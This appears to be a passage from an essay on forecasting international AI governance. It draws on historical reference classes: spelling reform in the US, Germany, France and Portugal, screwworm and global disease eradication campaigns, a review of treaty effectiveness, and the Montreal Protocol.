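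The Board began modestly, with a list of 300 words for which the leading dictionaries already accepted a simpler form. It asked supporters to sign a card promising to use the simpler forms, and more than 5,000 people had signed by August. The Board claimed no power to compel anyone. It understood the first-mover problem, and its *Handbook of Simplified Spelling* argues that "somebody must be willing to point the way".

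President Theodore Roosevelt volunteered, and on 20 August he ordered the Public Printer, Charles Stillings, to use the 300 spellings in all government publications. A week later he limited the order to the executive departments, and a week after that Stillings widened it again, apparently without the president's approval, according to *Simplified Spelling and the Cult of Efficiency in the “Progressiv” Era* (2010). In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles A. Stillings* (1906), Roosevelt argued that the government should be ahead of popular sentiment, and that the changes would last only if the public liked them.

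The public mostly laughed at the new spellings. *Teddy Roosevelt's Bold (But Doomed) Battle to Change American Spelling* (Daugherty, 2018) describes how London newspapers wrote about "Rusvelt" and "Andru Karnegi". In October the Chief Justice complained about "thru" in a government brief. On 12 December the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for printing any document in unconventional spelling. Daugherty gives the vote as 142 to 25, Children of the Code's *Background Research Notes* as 142 to 24, and the Theodore Roosevelt Center as unanimous, perhaps because the House passed a separate resolution the next day. Roosevelt gave up at once, less than four months after his order. He told a friend that fighting would not have saved the new spelling.

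The Board carried on for another 13 years and described its progress favorably. In 1916 it sent a questionnaire to American universities and colleges, and counted 57% as accepting its spellings and 18% as opposed. Accepting the spellings committed a college to little, and fewer than half of the colleges that did so, nearly 25% of the total, had agreed to use them in official publications. Carnegie judged the Board by what he saw in print, and in 1915 he complained that not one eastern newspaper had adopted the spellings. He left the Board nothing when he died in 1919, and it closed the following year after spending $283,000 of his money.

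Many spellings on the list are standard in America today, including "clue", "draft", "jail" and "labor". "Program" and "catalog", from an earlier list of twelve words, also caught on. "Kist", "thoro" and "rime" did not. But the New York Times found at the time that at least 131 of the 300 spellings on the list already appeared regularly in its pages. The Board's record looks good only if one includes the words that didn't need a campaign.

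Roosevelt's order may even have done harm. One history in Children of the Code's collection calls it an "unwise effort to hasten matters" that spoiled a sound plan of gradual change. Roosevelt could set a date for federal printing to adopt the new spellings, but he had no power over schools, and Congress controlled the printer's funding.

### Agreements among governments

German-speaking governments controlled the schools. Linguists from the two Germanies, Austria and Switzerland formed a working group in 1980. In 1988 two West German institutes proposed sweeping changes, including spelling "Kaiser" as "keiser", and the education ministers withdrew them after a public outcry. The version that survived was much milder. Its most visible rule replaces ß with ss after a short vowel, so "daß" becomes "dass".

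The German federal government's report to parliament, *Bericht zur Neuregelung der deutschen Rechtschreibung* (1999), lists eight countries whose representatives signed the joint declaration on German spelling reform on 1 July 1996, including Belgium, Italy, Romania and Hungary. The new rules were to take effect on 1 August 1998, with a transition period until 31 July 2005. Most people noticed the reform only after the signing. Hundreds of writers and scholars, including Günter Grass, then demanded its withdrawal. In *Die Rechtschreibreform in der öffentlichen Meinung*, Eroms (1998) analysed press reports, readers' letters and commentaries, and found the same arguments recurring throughout a debate that was often no longer factual.

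In July 1998 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the ministers could decide what schools taught, but that nobody outside the schools had to follow the new spelling. That September, 56.4% of voters in the state of Schleswig-Holstein rejected the new rules (Weiss, 1998, *Belemmerter Widerstand*). The vote obliged the state's schools to go back to the old spelling, but publishers had already converted the textbooks. The other states went ahead, so staying out mostly inconvenienced Schleswig-Holstein's own pupils, and its parliament overturned the result in 1999.

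The reform never became popular. In an April 2008 survey of 1,820 people for the Gesellschaft für deutsche Sprache's *Wie denken die Deutschen über ihre Muttersprache und über Fremdsprachen?* (2008), only 9% favoured the reform, 55% opposed it and 31% did not care. 79%, including more than half of the reform's supporters, agreed that it had left people unsure how to spell many words. A new council of experts had already removed the most disputed changes in a revision that took effect in August 2006. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which had returned to the old spelling in 2000, accepted most of the revised rules. The German government reported in 1999 that Austria and Switzerland had introduced the reform without problems, but some Swiss critics never accepted it. The Schweizer Orthographische Konferenz's *Zurück an den Start!* (2024) still calls the reform irreparable.

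France tried to reform its spelling by persuasion. In December 1990 the government published optional new spellings for about 2,000 words, with the approval of the Académie française. It set no date after which the old spellings would be wrong, and most newspapers and publishers kept using them. When textbook publishers announced in 2016 that they would use the 1990 spellings, many people protested as if the changes were new.

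Ten days after the French publication, seven Portuguese-speaking countries signed an agreement on a common spelling. It was to take effect in January 1994, once all seven had ratified it, but they missed the date. The agreement changed only about 1.6% of words in Portugal and 0.5% in Brazil, by the usual estimates. Because every country had to ratify, a matching problem had become a weakest-link problem, in which one slow parliament could hold up the rest. In 2004 the governments agreed that three ratifications would be enough. Brazil began using the new spelling in 2009 and Portugal's schools in 2011, while Angola and Mozambique held off.

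### Changes with a compulsory date

Scholars at Russia's Academy of Sciences began work on a simpler spelling in 1904, but the tsar's government never adopted it. After the revolution, the Bolsheviks made it compulsory with decrees in the winter of 1917–18 and in October 1918. Officials removed the abolished letters from printing shops so thoroughly that some printers lacked a letter they still needed inside words and used an apostrophe instead. Russians who had fled abroad, where the decrees did not apply, kept the old spelling for decades.

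Turkey's parliament voted on 1 November 1928 to replace the Arabic script with Latin letters. Newspapers had to change by 1 December and books by 1 January. Members of the commission that designed the alphabet had expected a transition of at least five years, with both scripts in use. One of them later recalled President Mustafa Kemal Atatürk replying that it would happen in three months or not at all. The experts had greatly underestimated how fast a determined government could move. It helped that only about one Turk in ten could read, so most people did not have to unlearn the old script.

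Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a purer matching problem than spelling, because a mismatch can kill. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway, since Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, the few drivers allowed on the roads stopped, crossed to the right and waited until 5 to continue. Accidents fell for a while, probably because people drove more carefully, and then returned to their earlier level.

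| Change | Preparation before the decision | From decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spelling | 13 years, from 1904 | Under a year |
| Turkish alphabet | A few months in 1928 | Two months |
| Swedish driving side | 8 years, from the referendum of 1955 | Four years |
| German spelling | 16 years, from 1980 | Two years, then a revision in 2006 |
| Portuguese spelling | 4 years, from talks in 1986 | 18 years in Brazil, longer elsewhere |
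| French spelling | About a year, from 1989 | No date set |

Agreement was not easy in any of these cases, even though the stakes were low and the aims harmless. Change came quickly where an authority could set a date and controlled the schools, presses or roads. Such an authority could override considerable public opposition, as in Sweden and Germany. But setting a date speeds up only the final stage. Someone who predicted in 1905 that Russia would simplify its spelling within ten years would have been wrong, although the plan that eventually succeeded was already under way.

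Authority is not sufficient either. Nazi Germany's education ministry prepared a spelling reform for the school year starting in 1944 and printed a million copies of the rules. Hitler postponed the reform as unimportant to the war, and it never took effect.

### Whether low stakes explain the failures

That episode supports an objection to using spelling reform as evidence about AI governance. People make little effort when little is at stake, so the failures may show only that nobody tried hard. Carnegie gave away about $350 million in his lifetime, and less than 0.1 per cent of it went to the Board. Roosevelt dropped the matter within a day of losing a vote. Governments would presumably try harder if they came to believe that advanced AI could kill their citizens.

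The objection is right about the American campaign. The failure to agree even on "thru" is therefore weaker evidence that people will never agree to limit AI, because the effort in the two cases plainly differs. Spelling reform succeeded in Turkey and Sweden, where governments put real money and political will into it.

Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for Germany. Governments there spent 16 years preparing the reform, defended it in the country's highest court and kept going after losing a referendum, but still had to retreat on part of it. Their opponents also worked hard despite the low stakes, because the burden fell on adults who could already spell, while most of the benefit would go to children who had not yet learned. *Simplified Spelling and the Cult of Efficiency* finds that some American critics accepted that the new spellings were more efficient but rejected them anyway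 for reasons of beauty, habit and tradition. Rules against rare disasters can have a similar problem, since the people they save may never know they benefited.

Higher stakes would also strengthen the opposition. A publisher that kept the old German spelling gained no advantage over its competitors, but an AI developer that ignores a pause may gain a great deal. Efforts for and against an agreement would therefore both increase, and we can't tell from the spelling cases which would grow faster. Those cases are a better guide to AI measures that nobody profits from avoiding, such as a common format for incident reports. For such measures, a forecaster should expect early endorsements and much later general use, unless a regulator sets a date and can enforce it.

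## Pest eradication

Hardly anyone profits from a parasite, so governments trying to eradicate one want the same thing. Eradication avoids both the incentive to cheat in arms control and the annoyance that spelling reform causes people who can already spell. However, the pest can return from any place that still has it, which makes eradication a weakest-link problem.

The campaign against the New World screwworm is a good example of large-scale coordination whose gains were later lost. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, mostly livestock but also deer, dogs and occasionally people. Governments from the United States to Panama spent about fifty years pushing it south to the Colombian border, but it spread from Panama back to Texas in about three.

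### The arithmetic of sterile flies

A female screwworm mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring. The sterile insect technique exploits this. Workers breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from aircraft in enormous numbers.

In 1955 the American entomologist Edward Knipling calculated how releasing sterile males should shrink an insect population. Suppose a region has one million wild females and one million wild males, and aircraft release two million sterile males in every generation. One male in three is then fertile, so a third of the females reproduce. If the population would otherwise replace itself, the next generation has about 333,000 females. The aircraft release another two million sterile males, so only one male in seven is fertile, and the generation after that has about 47,600 females. The following generation has about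 1,100, and the one after that has fewer than one.

Real fly populations can grow, and growth changes the result. If each female that mates with a fertile male leaves R daughters who survive to breed, F wild females and S sterile males produce a next generation of

R × F × F / (F + S).

The population shrinks only if S/F, the ratio of sterile to fertile males, exceeds R − 1. In *Sterile Insect Technique for the Elimination of Screwworm Flies*, Long (2019) works through a calculus textbook example with 10,000 females and a population that grows by 10% per generation (R = 1.1). The threshold is 1,000 sterile males, so releasing 900 fails and releasing 1,500 succeeds.

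The table shows Knipling's case without growth beside a case with an invented R of 5, where the threshold is four million sterile males for a million wild ones.

| Generation | No growth, 2 million sterile | R = 5, 3.5 million sterile | R = 5, 4.5 million sterile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 333,000 | 1,111,000 | 909,000 |
| 2 | 47,600 | 1,339,000 | 764,000 |
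| 3 | 1,100 | 1,852,000 | 554,000 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 | 3,204,000 | 304,000 |

With 4.5 million sterile males, the wild population disappears in the eighth generation, but with 3.5 million, more than three-quarters as many, the flies keep multiplying until they run out of hosts. Spending too little to reach the threshold slows the flies down but never eradicates them.

The threshold is also higher in practice than in Knipling's model. *A mathematical model for the efficient control of the New World screwworm* (Reyes and Barrio, 2026) assumes that a factory male is about half as good at mating as a wild one, which doubles the required ratio to eight sterile males for each wild one when R is 5. Factory flies can also get worse over time, because breeders unintentionally select the ones that do well in a factory. This weakened the American programme in the 1970s, until its managers replaced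 the stock with wild flies.

*The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* explains that if a programme above the threshold keeps releasing the same number of sterile flies, the ratio of sterile to wild flies rises every generation and the wild population declines faster. A programme that cuts releases to save money as the wild flies dwindle loses this advantage.

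### From Florida to Panama

The first field tests showed that the technique could eradicate the screwworm but was vulnerable to flies arriving from outside the treated area. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012), a review of area-wide campaigns against the screwworm, describes a trial of 1951–53 on Sanibel Island, 4 km off Florida. After eight weeks, every egg mass collected from wounded goats was sterile, but fertile flies kept arriving from the mainland, so the island never became free of the screwworm. In 1954 the researchers moved to Curaçao, which was more isolated, and eradicated the fly there in 14 weeks.

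Florida's legislature then put up $3 million towards a joint campaign with the federal government. The winter of 1957–58 was one of the coldest in the state's history and killed many wild flies, so fewer sterile flies were needed. The managers took advantage of the cold by raising production from 2 million flies a week to 14 million, and later to over 50 million. By the end of 1959 the southeastern states were free of screwworm. The campaign cost $10 million, about half of what the fly had been costing ranchers each year.

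Texas ranchers raised $3 million for a campaign to eradicate screwworm, the state matched it, and the federal government added $6 million. The campaign was supposed to take three years. It began in 1962, and in 1966 the authorities declared the whole country free of screwworm. But flies kept crossing from Mexico, and the United States had about 95,000 cases in 1972. The last locally acquired case in the Southwest came in 1982, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*. A 1962 forecast of eradication by 1966 would have been correct if it was judged by the official declaration, but sixteen years too early if it was judged by the last locally acquired case.

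The solution was to move the barrier south, where it could be shorter. The border with Mexico is about 2,400 km long, while the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico is 190 km wide. The United States and Mexico set up a joint commission in 1972 and opened a plant in 1976 that could produce 500 million flies a week. The campaign reached the isthmus in 1984. By then, studies had shown that a barrier in eastern Panama would need only 40 million flies a week, compared with 150 million at Tehuantepec, so it continued south.

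| Country | Result |
|---|---|
| Mexico | Declared free in 1991 |
| Guatemala and Belize | Declared free in 1994 |
| El Salvador | Declared free in 1995 |
| Honduras | Free in 1996 |
| Nicaragua | Last case in 1997 |
| Costa Rica | Last case in 1999 |
| Panama | Declared free in 2006 |

The eradication of the screwworm fly from Central America was an impressive piece of cooperation in a region that had little of it at the time. Aircraft began dropping sterile flies over El Salvador in October 1991, three months before the peace agreement that ended its civil war. The fly had also turned up in Libya in 1988, probably in livestock from South America, and two UN agencies worked with the Libyan government to remove it. The sterile flies for Libya came from the plant that the United States ran with Mexico, even though American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986. Libya recorded its last case in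 April 1991, and entomologists have since debated how much a cool winter contributed.

Agreement was easier than in arms control because each country gained from removing its own flies whatever its neighbours did, at least until the flies came back. No country had to disarm first or admit inspectors to a military base. The United States also paid most of the bill, because pushing the flies further south made its own herds safer. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether states will share a burden that none of them wants. Eradication still needed competent organisation, and a Jamaican campaign that began in 1996 ran into many problems and failed.

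### The return of the screwworm

Panama's screwworm cases rose from an average of 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023, according to *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, published by APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service. Panama declared an emergency in July 2023, and the fly spread through Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala, reaching Mexico in November 2024. Walzer put the region's total at almost 100,000 domestic animals by July 2025. By late October 2026, Central America and Mexico had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to the CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*.

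The speed suggests that the flies were carried at least part of the way. Reyes and Barrio used an estimate that a typical fly ends up about 7 km from its starting point after a week. At that rate, a population spreading at random would cover only about 60 km in the 16 months between Panama's emergency and Mexico's first case, but the distance is well over 1,000 km. Trucks carrying infested cattle could easily cover it. When Reyes and Barrio fitted their model to the Mexican state of Chiapas, the best-fitting version had flies spreading very little by themselves and new outbreaks starting in distant places about every nine weeks.

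The United States confirmed its first animal case of New World screwworm on 3 June 2026. Federal data showed 116 cases by 6 November (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*), and the total reached 128 by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). By 4 December it was 218, a figure taken second-hand from the same federal data through Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026). Of those cases, 163 were in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and 9 in Arizona. Texas had 37 new cases in the week to 4 December, after 24 and 13 in the two weeks before. The CDC knows of nobody who has caught the parasite inside the United States.

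Because the fly could return, the barrier's managers never stopped releasing sterile flies in eastern Panama. Mastrangelo and Welch described a weekly release of 25 to 50 million over 30,000 square kilometres, at a cost of $182 per square kilometre per year, or about $5.5 million a year in total. The benefit to ranchers in the protected countries was more than $1 billion a year. Welch worked for the American eradication programme, so he had an interest in a high benefit figure, and the barrier surely cost more once inspectors and vehicles are counted. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the benefit would still have far exceeded the cost.

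The governments gave up their spare capacity when the Mexican plant closed in September 2012, mainly for economic reasons, leaving the plant in Panama as the only source of sterile flies. The closure made sense as long as the barrier held, because maintaining a barrier takes far fewer flies than reversing a reinvasion. Texas Wildlife Association (2026) gives an estimate of 500 million flies a week to push the screwworm back out of the United States, which is what the Mexican plant could once produce. APHIS's *USDA Continues To Lead Aggressive National New World Screwworm (NWS) Response* gives the current release as 100 million a week for Mexico and Texas together, all from Panama.

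If the estimate of 500 million is about right, the current effort is below the threshold for the whole infested area. It can still exceed the threshold in one district at a time, which is how the original campaign advanced. Mexico has been building a second plant near the Guatemalan border, and in 2025 the US government announced a $750 million plant in Texas. The Texas plant will cost more than maintaining the barrier for a century at the price Mastrangelo and Welch gave.

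Reyes and Barrio calculate that sterile flies could eradicate the screwworm in 60 to 100 weeks if programmes release them at and within 120 km of each outbreak. The forecast is fairly weak, because the infected areas in the fitted model overlapped with the real ones by only 17%. It also leaves out politics. APHIS (2026) lists four border crossings that the United States reopened to Mexican cattle between August and November 2026, while American cases were rising. The cattle are inspected and treated first, but the decision shows how hard it is to keep a costly precaution in place when an industry wants its supply back.

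### How often eradication succeeds

Forecasters need a larger reference class than the screwworm alone. Pluess and colleagues (2012) collected 173 campaigns against 94 species of foreign plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. Tobin and colleagues (2014) built a database of 672 campaigns against insects and related animals in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010, and most of those with a known outcome also succeeded. The base rate for eradicating a newly arrived pest is therefore about one in two, far higher than one would expect from the record of disarmament plans.

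In a related analysis of 136 campaigns, Pluess and colleagues tested several factors that experts consider crucial, including how quickly the campaign began, how well scientists understood the species and whether the campaign took place on an island. Only the extent of the infestation made a statistically significant difference, with local campaigns succeeding more often than regional or national ones. Their larger study, however, found that campaigns did better if they started within four years of someone noticing the problem. It also found that campaigns did better in greenhouses and other man-made places than in the wild, and that international campaigns did relatively well in man-made places in Europe and the Americas.

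Tobin and colleagues likewise found that the size of the infested area and how easy the pest was to detect affected the result. Spending did not predict success. Larger infestations cost more, so expensive campaigns had often started late.

These rates are probably too high for a forecast about an ambitious campaign. Governments tend to start eradications that look feasible, and failures are less likely to reach the scientific literature. Successes in the databases can also be temporary. Curaçao eradicated the screwworm in 1954, but the fly came back in 1975, probably with imported livestock, and the island had to eradicate it again in 1977.

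### Five global campaigns

Eradicating something from the whole world is much harder, and only a few campaigns have attempted it. The table covers the five best known.

| Target | Campaign began | Announced date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1955 | About eight years in each country | World Health Organization gave up the global goal in 1969 |
| Smallpox | 1959, intensified in 1967 | End of 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 |
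| Guinea worm | 1986 | End of 1995 | 15 human cases in 2024; the date is now 2030 |
| Polio | 1988 | 2000 | Wild virus still in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025 |
| Rinderpest, a cattle plague | 1994 | 2010 | Last case in 2001, declaration in 2011 |

Two of the five campaigns succeeded. Earlier campaigns against yellow fever and yaws, a bacterial skin disease, had failed, so a base-rate forecast in 1966 would have given smallpox eradication a very low chance, as many experts did. The biologist René Dubos wrote in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as a library curiosity, alongside other social utopias. WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, did not believe that smallpox could be eradicated, and member states approved the money for the intensified campaign by a margin of two votes. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

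The pessimists about smallpox had used the wrong reference class. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of a vaccine that survives tropical heat protects for years. A team that found a case could therefore vaccinate everybody around it and stop the spread. Polio is harder because fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unnoticed. The mosquitoes that carry malaria became resistant to DDT, and planners left most of sub-Saharan Africa out of the eradication programme. Guinea worm looked as easy as smallpox until researchers found in 2012 that dogs in Chad were carrying it.

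Eradicating even an easy target requires every country to eliminate it. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination over rumours that the vaccine sterilised girls. Kano's suspension lasted about a year, and the virus spread from Nigeria to some 20 countries that had been free of it, as far away as Indonesia. The Nigerian states distrusted the people asking them to cooperate and, unlike a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, gained no advantage over anybody by refusing.

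War also blocks eradication campaigns, though combatants have sometimes stopped fighting to let them proceed. In 1995 former US president Jimmy Carter persuaded the two sides in Sudan's civil war to stop fighting for almost six months so that health workers could reach villages with Guinea worm. The ceasefire was temporary, so neither side had to trust the other to keep a lasting agreement. Much of today's remaining polio is in places where armed groups have kept vaccinators out or killed them.

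Once a pest is eradicated worldwide, countries can stop paying to control it. They stopped vaccinating against smallpox and have saved the money ever since. After a regional success, they have to keep paying because the pest survives nearby. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had cut malaria from millions of cases to fewer than 20 in 1963, but it stopped spraying and had more than half a million cases in 1968–69. African governments nearly eliminated rinderpest in a joint campaign between 1962 and 1976, then let vaccination lapse, and by the early 1980s the disease had spread across much of the continent again.

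In each case, success removed the reason to keep paying, because a finance minister sees a large bill for a disease that nobody has. Forecasters should therefore assign a higher probability to a group of countries achieving something together than to their still maintaining it twenty years later, and the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

### Targets and forecasts

Of the five global campaigns, only the one against rinderpest met its target date, though the formal declaration of eradication came a few months late. The smallpox campaign finished ten months late. The polio campaign has missed at least five announced dates for ending transmission of the wild virus (2000, 2005, 2012, 2014 and 2023), and the Guinea worm campaign has missed at least four.

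If each of the five polio eradication dates had been an independent forecast with a 50% chance of success, the chance of missing all five would have been about 3%. The results were not independent, because the same few districts in Pakistan and Afghanistan held up several of them. But a forecaster who misses twice for the same reason should become more cautious, and the later dates were no more cautious than the early ones. So either the planners were too optimistic or the dates were never meant as forecasts.

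There is a good case for the second explanation. Health ministers can be held to a date, and donors like to pay for projects that finish. WHO could hardly have raised money for polio eradication by announcing a 20% chance of success by 2000 and perhaps an even chance by 2030. On this view, the dates helped reduce cases. Wild poliovirus paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988 and 99 in 2024, while Guinea worm fell from an estimated 3.5 million cases a year to 15.

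As with proposals, the test is whether anyone relied on the date. The malaria planners did, and whatever the dates were meant to do, people spent money as though they were nearly certain to be met. The plan was about a year of preparation, four years of spraying and three of watching for the last cases, after which costs were supposed to fall sharply. The United States, which had provided most of the international money, stopped contributing to WHO's special malaria fund in 1963, when malaria was still common in much of Asia. Research on the disease had also declined, since few young scientists wanted to specialise in something that would soon be gone. When the dates slipped, countries had neither the money nor the experts to carry on.

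The polio programme also underestimated how long eradication would take, though less severely. Its plan for 2013 to 2018 had a $5.5 billion budget that was meant to finish the job, but donors then had to pay again. The screwworm campaign's planners made the same mistake with their three-year schedule for the Southwest. They avoided it in Panama, where they expected to release sterile flies for as long as South America had screwworms.

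Missed eradication dates are evidence of excessive optimism where budgets depended on them, and weak evidence of it elsewhere. But the errors are consistently in the same direction. The announced date for a joint goal is close to the earliest plausible one, so a forecaster who uses it as a central estimate will usually be too early. Pessimists who dismissed the goals altogether did no better, since smallpox and rinderpest have been eradicated.

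## International treaties in general and the ozone agreement

Unlike the target dates for eradicating polio and malaria, treaties bind the governments that join them, at least on paper. More than 250,000 exist, so they are an obvious reference class for a proposed AI treaty. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier of York University in Toronto published the first review of all the statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims. They concluded that most do not, except in trade and finance. The best-known environmental success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It went much further than most people expected.

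### What 224 studies found

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says his team spent ten years on the review. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and kept 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect in numbers. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, Poirier writes in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The whole analysis covered 53 treaties.

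The studies measured different things, from trade flows to children's health, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate). Chance alone rarely produces a value above about 2. If a study finds that a treaty cut a pollutant by 6%, with a standard error of 3 points, Z is 2. A study with four times as much data would have about half the standard error, so the same 6% cut would give a Z of 4. A pooled Z-statistic therefore reflects how reliably researchers detect an effect in the intended direction, but is a poor guide to how large the effect is.

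*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. One of the largest reductions in child labour came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

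Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. The team counted a treaty as enforceable if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties among a handful of countries did better than those among hundreds, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text each time they have to satisfy another government.

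The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, through public attention and contact between officials. Another explanation is that governments often sign a treaty when they have already decided to change course, in which case the figures measured from signing overstate the treaty's effect.

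### What the review cannot show

The 53 treaties are about 0.02% of all treaties and are not a random sample, because researchers study treaties that produce data and that people argue about. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties in the disappointing areas may be "insufficiently studied", so "no measurable effect" includes both treaties that failed and treaties whose effects nobody could detect.

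Each study also has to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, usually by comparing members with non-members. This works badly when almost every country has joined, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, because hardly any non-members are left. "More child labour" in such a study means more than the estimated level without the treaty. The worldwide total can still fall, as it did from about 246 million children in 2000 to 138 million in 2024.

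The security result deserves the least weight here. The review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out all bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow. Its finding that oversight makes no difference therefore does not contradict the history of arms control, in which rivals' ability to reach agreements depended on inspections.

The finding on enforcement is more solid because a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparison in advance. But governments tend to accept penalties in treaties they already mean to keep. Adding penalties to a treaty that governments intend to break might only persuade them not to sign.

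Poirier and Hoffman advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. That goes further than the evidence, since a weak treaty can lead to a strong one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research on the ozone layer and would count as a failure on its own, but the Montreal Protocol grew out of it two years later.

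The review does support a lower starting probability for forecasts that a treaty will change what its members do. Governments sign treaties all the time, so a forecaster can expect many proposed treaties to be signed eventually, but treaties have a worse record of changing behavior. In *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), a summary from York University, Poirier complains that leaders call for new treaties on the assumption that most of them work. Governance plans often rest on unwritten forecasts like this one.

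Trade may be the exception because each side has something to withhold. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so a country that raises its tariffs illegally can expect to lose access to other markets. Human rights treaties lack this protection because no government suffers directly when another mistreats its own citizens. Even trade treaties can disappoint on some measures. The 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 law considerably raised its imports of particular products, but not its total imports from the countries concerned.

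### What people expected before Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1977 the US Congress banned their use in most spray cans, and Jehn (2026) names Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden among the countries that led by example. These early steps were cheap because pumps could replace spray cans. American regulators proposed limits on other uses in 1980, but the proposal led to little action.

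Formal talks on international limits on CFCs opened in December 1986. The United States wanted cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community, whose companies exported large amounts, wanted only a cap on production. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that most observers had thought a deal impossible. Nine months after the talks opened, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998.

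This target turned out to be far too low. Members agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). Members have since almost entirely phased out nearly 100 chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Forecasters in 1986 underestimated how well countries would coordinate, as did those who accepted the 1987 target as the likely outcome.

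Research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals grew sharply after the Montreal Protocol, which is evidence against the popular explanation that industry already had substitutes and so gave up little. If that explanation were true, the Protocol would be a poor guide to harder cases. Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned the 14 most promising substitutes and compared them with those on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the number was not growing. After the Protocol, patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group and articles by about 500%.

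Dugoua also compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, built to track the substitutes closely before 1987. This second method gave smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Both methods show a substantial rise, but the large gap between their estimates makes the size of the effect uncertain.

Patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable, there should have been an immediate rush of patents. Chemists had known about the molecules on paper for decades, but they still had to find out whether the molecules were toxic and how to make them work in existing refrigerators.

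Other things besides the Protocol changed in those years. In March 1988 scientists firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, so companies could have expected stricter national laws even without a treaty. Dugoua finds that patents also rose for substitutes that never went into consumer goods, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely cause but does not rule out the expectation of national laws. Her evidence is still much better than that of Benedick, who wrote that the Protocol was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible" and cited only press articles.

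### Treaties that members gain by keeping

No world government can enforce treaties, so Scott Barrett asked in a 1994 paper which ones are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His answer is discouraging, and a simple version of his model shows why.

Suppose each of 100 identical countries can cut a pollutant at a cost of 2.5, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all of them cut, each gains 97.5, but a country that cuts alone loses 1.5. Three countries can form a treaty and gain 0.5 each. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would lose by continuing to cut and would stop. A fourth country would gain 1.5 if it joined but 3 if it stayed out. So the treaty stops at three members and achieves about 3% of the possible gain.

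If cutting costs 94.5, the same reasoning implies a treaty with 95 members, but even if every country cooperated, each would gain only 5.5. If cutting costs less than 1, every country cuts without a treaty. A treaty therefore attracts broad membership easily only where it adds little to what countries would gain without it.

A US government analysis from the time estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs without other countries. This is why Barrett counts ozone among the relatively easy problems. Jehn considers it especially hard, because the damage was invisible and built up slowly. Both can be right, since invisible damage makes it harder to get governments interested, but once they are interested,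 a high ratio of benefits to costs makes it easier to get them to agree.

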